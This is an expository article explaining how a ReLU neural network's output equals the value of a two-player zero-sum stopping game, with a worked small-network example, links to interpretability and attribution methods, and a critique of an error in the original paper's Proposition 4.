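# ReLU networks as two-player games, and what this offers interpretability

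## ReLU networks, two-player games and the questions interpretability asks

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units, each of which replaces a negative result with zero. In December 2025 the mathematicians Stéphane Gaubert and Yiannis Vlassopoulos proved that the output of such a network equals the value of a game between two players, one trying to raise a payment and the other trying to lower it. Play starts at the output and moves back towards the input, and the numbers that enter the network are the rewards at the end of the game.

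The result also bears on interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum, Turn-Based, Stopping Games*, a talk at the French mathematics institute IHES in May 2026, Vlassopoulos (2026) presented the game as a way to understand the structure of networks that people mostly treat as black boxes. He claims in his abstract that this has consequences for interpreting a network that acts as a classifier. That claim needs checking, because the equality is exact and anyone with a network's weights can already compute every number inside it. Restating the network as a game helps only if it reveals something that is hard to see from the weights and activations, or makes it easier to compute.

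### The network and its linear pieces

A feedforward network arranges its units, the neurons, in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, its bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which is the function max(0, z). With incoming numbers z1, …, zk, weights w1, …, wk and bias b, the neuron's output is

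max(0, w1z1 + … + wkzk + b).

A neuron is active on a given input if its pre-activation is positive. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos number the layers from the output (layer 1) back to the input (layer L), so the numbers rise as the game proceeds.

Their own example is small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons with outputs y1 and y2, and one output neuron:

y1 = max(0, 7x1 − 8x2 + 42)
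y2 = max(0, −x1 − 2x2 + 33)
output = max(0, 7 + 2y1 − 5y2)

At the input (10, 5), the hidden pre-activations are 70 − 40 + 42 = 72 and −10 − 10 + 33 = 13. Both are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and the output is 7 + 144 − 65 = 86.

Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. The input space splits into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the argument layer by layer. They fix an activation pattern, which lists the active neurons. In the first hidden layer, every pre-activation is an affine function of the inputs. An active neuron outputs that function, and an inactive one outputs 0. The next layer forms weighted sums of these outputs, which are also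 affine, and the same step repeats up to the network's output. The pattern holds when the inputs satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides.

In the example, three neurons allow eight conceivable patterns, of which six occur.

| Hidden neuron 1 | Hidden neuron 2 | Output neuron | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | active | 19x1 − 6x2 − 74 | (10, 5) gives 86 |
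| active | active | inactive | 0 | (0, 0) gives 0 |
| active | inactive | active | 14x1 − 16x2 + 91 | (30, 5) gives 431 |
| inactive | active | active | 5x1 + 10x2 − 158 | (0, 16) gives 2 |
| inactive | active | inactive | 0 | (0, 10) gives 0 |
| inactive | inactive | active | 7 | (0, 20) gives 7 |

In the missing patterns, hidden neuron 2 and the output neuron are both inactive. This cannot happen, because when y2 = 0 the output neuron's pre-activation is at least 7.

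The pieces meet without a jump. If x2 stays at 5 and x1 rises from 10 to 30, hidden neuron 2 switches off at x1 = 23. The formulas on both sides of that boundary give 333 there, and only the slope changes, from 19 to 14 per unit of x1. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) states that nonlinearity occurs only at the boundaries where regions connect. A large network has a great many boundaries. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of regions may grow exponentially with depth, and for most networks nobody can compute the whole arrangement exactly. However, Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all choices of weights, a region in a network with d inputs has on average at most 2d neighbours, whatever the network's depth or width.

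From here on, a linear region means a set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. The table has six activation patterns but only five functions, because the output is 0 under two patterns whose regions are adjacent. Some researchers would count one linear region there and others two; Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in common use. The finer division, by activation pattern, reappears in the game.

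### From one decision-maker to two opponents

The simplest relative of the game is the Markov decision process, which has a single player. At each stage, the system is in one of finitely many states. The player chooses an action and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that also depend on the current state and action. After a fixed number of stages, the process ends and the player collects a terminal reward that depends on the final state. At each stage, a discount factor γ multiplies all later rewards. A policy is a rule that fixes the player's action at each state, and a trajectory is one complete play. The value of a state is the highest expected total reward that any policy achieves from that state.

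Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games added an opponent and introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the zero-sum case, one player, Min, pays the total reward to the other, Max. Shapley let both players choose at the same time, so they may need to randomise. In an example from Renault (2019), *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, with one stage to play, the first player earns 1 if the two players' choices differ and 0 if they match. An opponent who foresees the first player's choice can always match it, but choosing by coin toss guarantees the first player an average of ½.

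Turn-based games avoid this difficulty because each state belongs to one player, and only that player chooses there. That player can compare the available actions and take the best, so both players have optimal policies without randomness, although the next state may still be random. If Max owns every state where there is a choice, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, as *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* points out.

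With two players, "best" needs a definition that covers both. Write V(π, σ) for the expected total reward when Max follows policy π and Min follows policy σ. A pair (π\*, σ\*) is a saddle point if

V(π, σ\*) ≤ V(π\*, σ\*) ≤ V(π\*, σ)

for every π and every σ. Neither player gains by deviating alone. The number in the middle is the value of the game, and it comes out the same whether Max or Min has to announce a policy first.

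A stopping game leaves the mover just two actions. To stop is to send play to a "cemetery" state, which it never leaves and where all rewards are 0. To continue is to collect the reward r(s) of the current state s and let chance choose the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s). The values then follow from the Shapley-Bellman recursion, which starts from the terminal rewards and works back one stage at a time:

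at a state where Max moves, V(s) = max(0, r(s) + γ(s) Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′));
at a state where Min moves, V(s) = min(0, r(s) + γ(s) Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)).

The justification follows Renault, who gives it for Shapley's more general model. A player who makes the best choice now and plays optimally afterwards secures at least the number on the right-hand side. By the same reasoning, the opponent can prevent anything better, so the value equals that number. The line for Max has the form of a ReLU neuron, with the reward in place of the bias.

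Discount factors usually lie between 0 and 1. In games without an end, a factor below 1 keeps the total payoff finite, and Renault uses it to show that the equations have only one solution. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's "ReLU net game" has a fixed last stage, so this restriction is unnecessary and the discount factor may exceed 1.

### A two-stage game solved by hand

Suppose play begins in state A, where Max moves. If Max continues, Max collects 2, the discount factor is 2, and a fair coin sends play to state B or state C. Max also moves at B. If Max continues there, Max pays 1, and another fair coin decides whether the terminal reward is 6 or 0. Min moves at C. If Min continues, Min pays Max 1 and play ends with a terminal reward of −4, which means that Max pays Min 4. The discount factor at B and C is 1, and either player can stop for 0.

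The recursion starts at the later stage. At B, continuing gives Max −1 + ½ · 6 + ½ · 0 = 2. This is more than 0, so Max continues and B has value 2. At C, continuing gives 1 − 4 = −3. Min prefers this to 0, so Min continues and C has value −3. At A, continuing gives 2 + 2 · (½ · 2 + ½ · (−3)) = 1, so Max continues and the game has value 1.

The trajectory through B to the reward of 6 has a total of 2 + 2 · (−1) + 2 · 6 = 12 and probability ¼. The other trajectory through B has a total of 0, also with probability ¼, and the one through C has a total of −4 with probability ½. The expected total is 1, though no single play has that total. The policies also form a saddle point, because the expected total would rise to 4 if Min stopped at C, and would fall to 0 if Max stopped at A or to −1 if Max continued at A and then stopped at B.

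If we replace the terminal reward of −4 with an unknown number z, state C has value min(0, 1 + z), and A has value max(0, 4 + min(0, 1 + z)). A's value is 0 for z up to −5, then 5 + z until z reaches −1, and 4 from there on. It is a piecewise-linear function of z, and its slope changes exactly where a player switches between stopping and continuing, which Max does at z = −5 and Min at z = −1.

### What an explanation may be asked for

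Much of interpretability is attribution, which assigns scores to the things that may have contributed to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores the inputs, component attribution scores internal parts such as neurons or layers, and data attribution scores the training examples. The ReLU net game starts from finished weights and contains no training examples, so data attribution does not apply to it.

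Even in the small network, the question of which inputs mattered has several reasonable answers. At (10, 5) the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is 19 for x1 and −6 for x2. One can also set an input to 0 and recompute. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 86 to 0, and setting x2 to 0 raises it to 116. The gradient describes small changes around the actual input, while setting an input to 0 compares the actual input with a distant one. When x1 is set to 0, that distant input is in another linear region.

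The same test applies to the network's internal parts. Forcing y1 to 0 takes the output to 0, and forcing y2 to 0 takes it to 151, so hidden neuron 1 raised the output and hidden neuron 2 lowered it. In larger systems, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. There may be more than one such subset. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a toy network of six logical components whose combined output always equals one of its two inputs. One component alone reproduces that output, and so does a pair of other components. A claim that certain components produced the output therefore depends on the criterion used to select them.

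Another question is how a network behaves on all inputs near the actual one. Hadad and colleagues treat this as a verification problem, which is to decide whether any input that meets a given condition produces an output specified as unsafe. Testing samples cannot rule this out, since an untested input may fail. In experiments on vision models, they found that tiny changes to the input could make circuits chosen by sampling stop matching the full network. For piecewise-linear networks and conditions, exact answers are possible in principle, but verifiers often save time by relaxing the problem and returning bounds.

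In the example, all three neurons stay active when x1 ranges from 9 to 11 and x2 from 4 to 6, so the output is 19x1 − 6x2 − 74 throughout this box and its exact range is easy to find. The minimum is 61, at (9, 6), and the maximum is 111, at (11, 4). A method that bounds the output over this box should give an interval that contains this range, and the closer the interval's ends are to 61 and 111, the more informative it is.

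### Two other games

Game theory had entered interpretability well before 2025, through a different game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a feature-attribution method in which the players are the input features and they cooperate. A coalition is a subset of the features, and its payoff is the model's output when only those features are known. The score of feature i among n features is its Shapley value,

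φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that lack i and |S| is the number of features in S. This equals the average change in the output when i joins, over all orders in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose explanation is a sum of feature effects, only these scores satisfy three conditions they call local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores, together with a baseline, add up to the output.

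The small network needs four evaluations. Exact SHAP uses the expected output given the known features. Lundberg and Lee derive a cruder approximation, which sets each unknown feature to its average, by assuming independent features and a linear model. Suppose that average is 0 for both features. The output is then 0 with neither feature known, 116 with only x1 known, 0 with only x2 known and 86 with both known. Feature x1 adds 116 if it becomes known first and 86 if it becomes known second, so its score is the average, 101. Feature x2 adds 0 or −30, so its score is −15. The two scores sum to 86.

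This calculation involves no hidden neurons, so a different network with the same four outputs would receive identical scores. The ReLU net game, by contrast, has two opponents however many features there are, its states correspond to neurons, and its rules come from the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), by Zimmermann and colleagues, calls the two approaches complementary because SHAP treats the model as a black box and explains what features contribute relative to a baseline, while the backward game tracks how relevance passes through the network's interior. It also notes that Gaubert and Vlassopoulos had not themselves linked their game to attribution. The two approaches are easy to confuse partly because Shapley published both the Shapley value and the model of stochastic games in 1953.

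Another paper, *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016), turns training into a game. A "protagonist" at each unit beyond the input chooses the weights entering that unit. An "antagonist" chooses, for each training example, an affine function that lies below the loss, and "zannis" do the same for the activation function at each unit. All players move at once. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone, exactly when the weights are a critical point of the training problem (or, if the weights are constrained, meet the corresponding optimality conditions) and the other players respond optimally. The theory requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though smooth functions can approximate it as closely as one likes.

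In that game, the players choose the weights, and training may settle at an equilibrium. The ReLU net game instead treats the weights as part of the rules, and play corresponds to evaluating the network on a single input. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos also reinterpret training, as the inverse problem of finding transition probabilities and rewards for a game that turns given terminal rewards into the desired values.

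## How a ReLU network is turned into a game

The Shapley-Bellman recursion at a Max state, max(0, r + γ Σ P V), matches a ReLU neuron, max(0, b + Σ w y), if the bias b serves as the reward and the weighted sum Σ w y of the incoming numbers can replace γ Σ P V. But probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, while the example's output neuron has weights 2 and −5, one of which is negative and which add up to −3. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, solve this by moving the size of the weights into the discount factor and using their signs to determine whose turn it is.

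### The rules

Each neuron gives the game two states, a Max state where Max moves and a Min state where Min moves. Each input also has a Max state and a Min state, but play ends on arrival there, so neither player moves. The game has one more state, called the cemetery. The small network has three neurons and two inputs, so its game has eleven states.

Play starts at the Max state of the output neuron. At any neuron, the player whose turn it is may stop, which sends play to the cemetery and ends all payments. If the player continues instead, four things happen:

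1. The player collects the neuron's bias from the opponent, or pays it if the bias is negative. Rewards count as payments to Max, so the reward is b at the Max state and −b at the Min state.
2. The neuron's discount factor γ multiplies all later payments. It is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that enter the neuron.
3. Chance picks one of the neurons or inputs that feed this neuron. The probability of each is the absolute value of its weight divided by γ.
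4. If that weight is positive, the same player has the next turn. If it is negative, the turn passes to the opponent.

When play reaches input j, the player whose turn it is collects xj from the opponent, so the terminal reward is xj at the Max state and −xj at the Min state. The weights and biases fix all the other rules. Changing the network's input therefore changes only these final payments, which both players know before the first move.

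For the small network, the rules are as follows.

| Neuron | Bias | Discount factor | Where play goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output neuron | 7 | 2 + 5 = 7 | hidden neuron 1 with probability 2/7, same player; hidden neuron 2 with probability 5/7, other player |
| Hidden neuron 1 | 42 | 7 + 8 = 15 | x1 with probability 7/15, same player; x2 with probability 8/15, other player |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 33 | 1 + 2 = 3 | x1 with probability 1/3, other player; x2 with probability 2/3, other player |

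In one possible play at the input (10, 5), Max continues at the output neuron and collects 7. Chance picks hidden neuron 2, and since its weight is −5, the turn passes to Min. Min continues and collects the bias of 33, which counts seven times, so Max loses 231. Chance then picks x2. Its weight is −2, so the turn returns to Max, who collects 5, which counts 7 · 3 = 21 times and adds 105. Max's total is 7 − 231 + 105 = −119, although the network's output is 86. Only the expected total over all plays has to equal the output.

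The division in rule 3 fails if all the weights entering a neuron are 0. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos assume that this never happens. *Playing the Network Backward*, which adapts the same construction, sends play to the cemetery in that case, after the player collects the bias.

### Why each neuron needs two states

A ReLU neuron never has a negative output, but it can still lower the input to the neurons it feeds. At (10, 5), hidden neuron 2 has the output 13 and contributes −5 · 13 = −65 to the output neuron. In the game, this contribution is the discount factor 7 times the probability 5/7 times the value of the next state. The first two numbers multiply to 5, so the next state must have the value −13. It must therefore be a Min state, because Max can always stop for 0 and so a Max state never has a negative value. Min can also stop for 0, so a Min state never has a positive value.

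The two states of a neuron are exact mirror images because

min(0, −z) = −max(0, z)

for every number z. Reversing the sign of everything that Max compares gives what Min compares, and the best choice for Min then has the opposite value.

Whose turn it is therefore indicates the sign of the combined weight so far. Max has the first turn, so Max moves after an even number of negative weights and Min moves after an odd number. Play can reach the same place with either player to move. For example, the input x2 affects the output through hidden neuron 1 with a combined weight of 2 · (−8) = −16, so play along that route arrives at the Min state of x2. It also affects the output through hidden neuron 2 with a combined weight of (−5) · (−2) = 10, so play along that route arrives at the Max state of x2.

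In a network this small, play from the usual start never reaches some states, such as the Min state of hidden neuron 1. Play reaches them if it starts at the Min state of the output neuron instead. Every value then changes sign, and the game gives the negative of the network's output.

Substituting the recursion for the hidden neurons into the one for the output neuron puts the whole game in a single line:

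output = max(0, 7 + 2 · max(0, 7x1 − 8x2 + 42) + 5 · min(0, x1 + 2x2 − 33)).

The weight −5 has become a positive factor, and Min's choice appears as a minimum. Piecewise-linear functions were expressed with maxima and minima before this game existed, but here the maxima and minima follow the layers of the network.

### Discount factors above 1

In the ReLU net game, dividing the weights by a discount factor γ turns them into probabilities, and multiplying by γ afterwards restores their size. The weights of a trained network can be any size, so γ can be any positive number. These discount factors do not express that later money is worth less than money now, as a discount factor below 1 usually does in economic models. In the example, a payment at an input is multiplied by 7 · 15 = 105 if play came through hidden neuron 1.

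Factors of this size cause no problem, because the network's depth fixes the last stage in advance, so every total has finitely many terms. Shapley's condition was weaker. According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, he introduced stochastic games requiring that play end with probability 1.

The discount factors also limit how much the output can change when the inputs change. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove that if no input changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most δ times the product of the layers' largest discount factors. In the example, this product is 7 · 15 = 105. The network's steepest piece is 14x1 − 16x2 + 91, where raising x1 by δ and lowering x2 by δ raises the output by 30δ, so the bound is 3.5 times larger than necessary. The bound can also be derived without the game, because the largest discount factor in a layer is a standard norm of that layer's weight matrix.

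### Play runs backwards and the recursion runs forwards

The game starts at the network's output and moves towards its input. In the recursion, the value of a state depends on an average over the states that can come next. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum over the neurons that feed it, so the two match only if those neurons are the next states.

To judge what continuing is worth at the output neuron, Max needs the values at the hidden neurons, which depend on the terminal rewards. The Shapley-Bellman recursion therefore starts at the end of the game, which is the network's input, and finishes at the start of the game, which is the network's output. Mathematicians call it a backward recursion because it runs against the direction of play, but it runs in the same direction as the network. Vlassopoulos describes it as "minimax dynamic programming".

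Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's numbering of the layers is off by one in one place. Their general formula for the network has L weight matrices and applies the Lth to the input, which would put the input at stage L + 1, but the boundary condition of the recursion puts it at stage L. Their worked example, which agrees with the boundary condition, has two weight matrices and three stages, with the output neuron at stage 1, the hidden neurons at stage 2 and the inputs at stage 3. On this count, a game with L stages corresponds to a network with L − 1 layers of weights. The discrepancy does not affect the theorem.

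### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's paper concerns every neuron of the network. If a neuron has the output y on the input x, and the terminal rewards come from x, then

value at the neuron's Max state = y,
value at the neuron's Min state = −y.

The network's output is the special case where the neuron is in layer 1. A network with several outputs needs only one game, with a different starting state for each output.

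The proof is by induction on the layers, from input to output. At input j, the two values are xj and −xj, because those are the terminal rewards.

For the induction step, suppose the statement holds in layer l + 1. Take a neuron in layer l with bias b, discount factor γ and weights wj on the outputs yj of layer l + 1. Its pre-activation is z = b + Σ wj yj.

Consider the neuron's Max state first. If Max continues, Max collects b, and play goes to neuron j with probability |wj|/γ. Multiplying by the discount factor γ leaves |wj| times the value of the next state. There are two cases:

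- If wj is positive, Max keeps the turn. The next state has the value yj, and the contribution is |wj| · yj = wj yj.
- If wj is negative, the turn passes to Min. The next state has the value −yj, and the contribution is |wj| · (−yj) = wj yj.

The contribution is wj yj in both cases, so continuing is worth b + Σ wj yj = z. Stopping is worth 0. Max chooses the larger, so the value is max(0, z), the neuron's output y.

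At the Min state, the reward is −b. If the weight wj is positive, Min keeps the turn, so the next state has the value −yj and contributes −wj yj. If wj is negative, the turn passes to Max, so the next state has the value yj and contributes |wj| · yj = −wj yj. Continuing is therefore worth −z. Min takes the smaller of 0 and −z, which is −max(0, z) = −y, and this completes the induction.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos write out the part for Max and note that the part for Min is dual. *Playing the Network Backward* proves both parts together, for a version of the game that separately records what each player receives. The difference between the two players' totals is the value of the original game.

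The proof doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained, so it applies to a network with random weights as well as to one that has learned to recognise faces. The equality alone therefore gives no information about what a network has learned. Any such information would have to come from the particular probabilities, rewards and choices in the network's game.

### The recursion at (10, 5)

At the input (10, 5), the terminal rewards are 10 and 5 at the Max states and −10 and −5 at the Min states. At stage 2, the recursion gives:

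hidden neuron 1, Max state: max(0, 42 + 15 · (7/15 · 10 + 8/15 · (−5))) = max(0, 42 + 30) = 72
hidden neuron 1, Min state: min(0, −42 + 15 · (7/15 · (−10) + 8/15 · 5)) = min(0, −42 − 30) = −72
hidden neuron 2, Max state: max(0, 33 + 3 · (1/3 · (−10) + 2/3 · (−5))) = max(0, 33 − 20) = 13
hidden neuron 2, Min state: min(0, −33 + 3 · (1/3 · 10 + 2/3 · 5)) = min(0, −33 + 20) = −13

At stage 1, it gives:

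output neuron, Max state: max(0, 7 + 7 · (2/7 · 72 + 5/7 · (−13))) = max(0, 7 + 79) = 86
output neuron, Min state: min(0, −7 + 7 · (2/7 · (−72) + 5/7 · 13)) = min(0, −7 − 79) = −86

The value of the game is 86, as the theorem requires.

All three pre-activations are positive here, so no player wants to stop. At (30, 5), Min stops at hidden neuron 2, because continuing would bring Min the bias of 33 but then an expected loss of 30 + 10 = 40, for a net loss of 7. The state therefore has the value 0. The Max state of hidden neuron 1 has the value 212, so the value of the game is 7 + 2 · 212 = 431. If Min had to continue, it would be 466. In the network, the ReLU at hidden neuron 2 produces the same difference of 35 by replacing the pre-activation of −7 with 0.

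Each player has a choice at three states and so has eight policies, which makes 64 pairs of policies to compare. The recursion solves the game with only one comparison at each of the six states. Three comparisons are enough, because the values at the Min states are the negatives of the values at the Max states. The recursion is then the ordinary evaluation of the network, with each weight split into a probability, a discount factor and a change of turn, so solving the game takes no less work than running the network. Each activation is now also an expected total over plays between two opponents who both choose well.

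### Networks in which Min never moves

The turn can pass from one player to the other only along a connection with a negative weight. If no weight is negative, Max moves at every neuron that play reaches, and Min has nothing to decide. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos point out that the game is then a Markov decision process.

Negative weights on the inputs do not change this, because they lead to Min states at the end of the game, where neither player makes a choice. In the small network, Min has a decision only because of the weight −5. If that weight were 5, Max would move at both hidden neurons, and the output at (10, 5) would be 7 + 144 + 65 = 216.

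A game with only one player cannot reproduce every ReLU network. For any fixed policy of Max, the expected total is an affine function of the terminal rewards and therefore of the network's input. The game's value at each input is the largest of these affine functions, so it is convex. The slope of a convex function never falls along a straight line, but the small network's slope does. On the line x2 = 5, its slope with respect to x1 falls from 19 to 14 at x1 = 23, where Min switches from continuing to stopping at hidden neuron 2. Up to that point, each unit increase in x1 reduces Min's gain at that neuron by 1, which adds 5 to the output. Beyond it, Min stops, so x1 no longer affects the output through that neuron.

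### Networks without a ReLU at the output

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's formula has a ReLU in every layer, including the output layer. Most classifiers have no ReLU in the output layer, which produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Logits can be negative, unlike the value at a Max state.

The remedy is to remove the stop action at the output neurons, so that the player there has to continue. The value at the Max state is then z instead of max(0, z), and the value at the Min state is −z. The rest of the proof stays the same. At the input (0, 0), for example, the hidden neurons output 42 and 33, and the output neuron's pre-activation is 7 + 84 − 165 = −74. The value of the game is then −74, whereas with the stop action Max would stop on the first move and the value would be 0.

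This choice affects what one can explain with the game. *Playing the Network Backward* keeps a ReLU on the logit in its formal definition of the network. If the logit is negative, Max stops immediately and no play reaches an input. A method that scores each input by the play that reaches it then gives every input a score of 0, even though the logit depends on the inputs.

Other activation functions require changes to the game. For softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, Gaubert and Vlassopoulos keep the states and transition probabilities but change the rewards.

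### Training as the search for a game

Training can be seen as an inverse game problem, in which the terminal rewards (the training inputs) and the values (the desired outputs) are known and the task is to find rules that connect them. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos compare it to inverse optimal control, where there is a single decision-maker and researchers typically try to infer the objective behind observed decisions.

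Gaubert and Vlassopoulos name the rewards and the transition probabilities as the unknowns, but the discount factors must be unknowns too. The weights 2 and −5 give the same probabilities, 2/7 and 5/7, as the weights 4 and −10. Only the discount factor, 7 for the first pair and 14 for the second, distinguishes them. The solution must also be a game in which the Max and Min states of each neuron mirror each other.

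The paper proposes no algorithm for finding such a game, but anyone can obtain one by training a network as usual and applying the construction to its weights. A method that searched among games directly would be useful if it were faster than ordinary training, or if it could find networks whose games are easy to understand. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos report no experiments with such a method.

Even perfect data on a network's inputs and outputs would not determine its game. Suppose someone doubles the weights and bias of hidden neuron 1, to 14, −16 and 84, and halves the weight on its output from 2 to 1. The neuron's output doubles but is weighted half as much, so the network's output stays the same for every input. The game changes, however, because the output neuron's discount factor becomes 6, and play moves from there to hidden neuron 1 with probability 1/6 instead of 2/7. The discount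 factor of hidden neuron 1 also rises from 15 to 30.

The probability 2/7 is therefore not a reliable measure of hidden neuron 1's importance, since it changes under a rescaling that leaves the network's behaviour the same. The product of the probabilities and discount factors along a complete route is more stable. For the route from the output through hidden neuron 1 to x1, it is 14 both before the rescaling (7 · 2/7 · 15 · 7/15) and after it (6 · 1/6 · 30 · 7/15).

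## What the players' choices say about a prediction

Rescaling a neuron changes the game's probabilities and discount factors but not the players' choices. For example, doubling the weights and bias of hidden neuron 1 raises its pre-activation at (10, 5) from 72 to 144, and Max continues there in both cases. The choices are therefore more stable than the probabilities as a basis for interpretation. At each input, the players' choices form a pair of optimal policies, one for Max and one for Min.

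### The optimal policies are the activation pattern

As the proof of the theorem showed, stopping at a neuron with pre-activation z is worth 0, and continuing is worth z at the Max state and −z at the Min state. Max therefore continues if z is positive, meaning the neuron is active, and stops if z is negative. Min wants the smaller number, and −z is below 0 exactly when z is positive, so Min makes the same choices. If z is 0, stopping and continuing are worth the same to both players.

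"Optimal" here means optimal at every state, including states that play never reaches. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos impose the saddle-point inequalities at each state, and the rule depends on this. At (0, 0), Max stops on the first move, so Max's choice at hidden neuron 1 doesn't affect the result. Only the requirement to play optimally from every state determines that choice. The pre-activation of neuron 1 is 42, so Max would continue from it.

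The small game has 64 pairs of policies, and in eight of them the players agree at every neuron. Ties aside, only six of those eight are ever optimal, and these are the six activation patterns that occur. Max's optimal policy determines Min's, and running the network gives both.

Ties mostly arise on the boundaries between regions. At (23, 5), the pre-activation of hidden neuron 2 is 0, and the output is 333 whether Min stops there or continues. But a tie can also fill a whole region. Stargalla and colleagues give an example network without biases in which one neuron in the second hidden layer receives only the output of a neuron that computes max(0, −y), where y is the second input. The later neuron's pre-activation is 0 across the half-plane where y is positive, so the players are indifferent there and several policies are optimal, which means a convention is needed to choose one. In the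 theorems of *Playing the Network Backward*, the players stop at ties, which gives the activation pattern, although in the accompanying code they continue.

### A slip in Proposition 4

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos state a different rule for Min. Their Proposition 4 gives Max's policy as above but sets Min's policy to one minus Max's, so Min would continue exactly where the neuron is inactive. Their introduction gives the same formula, and a figure caption describes the two players' patterns as opposites.

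The recursion contradicts the formula in Proposition 4, which always gives Min's worse action unless there is a tie. At (10, 5), Min can stop at hidden neuron 2 for 0 or continue for −13. Min continues because −13 is lower, which gives the value of 86. Under the formula, Min would stop, and the value would be 7 + 144 = 151. At (30, 5), Min would continue at a loss under the formula, which gives 466 instead of 431.

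The error comes from one line of the proof. For Max, the proof correctly compares the worth of continuing with 0. For Min, it reverses the inequality but keeps Max's expression for the worth of continuing. That expression also changes sign at a Min state, which cancels the reversal, so the correct condition for Min is the same as for Max.

The main theorem survives, because its proof uses only the values and never the policies. The formula would do damage in the paper's next proposition, which writes the output as a sum over the paths that the optimal policies allow. That proposition is correct for the policies that really are optimal and false for the ones that the formula describes. The paper's own treatment of softplus networks also disagrees with the formula. There the players randomise, and both continue with probability

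1 / (1 + exp(−z/τ)),

where τ is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. As τ falls to 0, this probability goes to 1 for positive z and to 0 for negative z, for Max and Min alike.

*Playing the Network Backward* states the rule correctly. Its Theorem 5 describes an equilibrium, unique except at ties, in which both players follow the same strategy and continue if and only if the pre-activation is positive. In the paper's worked example, Min would collect 40 by continuing at a certain neuron, but Max would collect 100, leaving Min 60 behind, so Min stops. That neuron's pre-activation is −60, and under Proposition 4 Min would continue. The paper lists two changes to the original game that matter for attribution, but neither concerns the policies, so the discrepancy may have gone unnoticed.

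As of December 2026, Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's paper seems to have only one version, dated 24 December 2025. There is no mention of a correction in the abstract of Vlassopoulos's May 2026 talk.

### Policies are finer than linear pieces

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos also remark that the linear pieces of the network's function "correspond exactly to optimal policies". This correspondence holds in only one direction. With both policies fixed, the expected total is an affine function of the input, so if the slope changes, at least one player must have changed a choice.

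The converse fails because the small network outputs 0 under two adjacent activation patterns. On the line from (0, 0) to (0, 6), Max's plan for hidden neuron 1 changes at x2 = 5.25, but the output stays at 0.

One might object that this change is invisible in play, since Max stops at the output neuron in both cases. If we compare only the choices at states that play reaches, the small network has five different policies and five affine functions, and the correspondence is restored. This repair doesn't work in general. Consider a network with one input x and no ReLU at the output:

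output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This equals x for every x. At x = 3, Max continues at the first hidden neuron and Min stops at the second. At x = −3, Max stops and Min continues. Play reaches both neurons at both inputs, and both players' choices change, but the function is the same straight line. For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give the exact condition under which the kinks of several neurons cancel like this.

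Stargalla and colleagues give six definitions of a linear region. Two count activation patterns, either all of them or only those whose regions have full dimension, and the players' policies match this kind. The other four depend only on the function the network computes. In the small network, the first two definitions give six regions and the other four give five. For a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), they find seven activation patterns but only three affine functions. They prove that the first two definitions never give fewer regions than the other four. Defining regions by activation pattern is common. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, assigns each region a unique activation pattern.

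A change of policy is therefore a change in the network's internal computation, which may not affect its output. This might help someone studying how the network computes, but it will produce false alarms for someone trying to detect when its behaviour changes.

### How many policies a network uses

With N neurons there are at most 2^N activation patterns, so at most 2^N optimal policies for each player if ties are broken by a fixed rule. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, review the tighter bounds. One of them, due to Montúfar in 2017, uses the fact that n neurons cannot cut a low-dimensional space into 2^n pieces. If a layer has n neurons and no earlier layer, including the input, is narrower than d, the layer contributes a factor of

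C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. For two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, the factor is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 per layer. The bound is then 3,136, compared with 2^20, or about a million.

A 2018 bound by Serra and colleagues also accounts for inactive neurons. In the small network, if both hidden neurons are inactive, the output neuron receives a constant input, so it cannot switch. If we count the output neuron as a ReLU neuron too, the first two bounds both give eight patterns, Serra's gives seven, and the true number is six.

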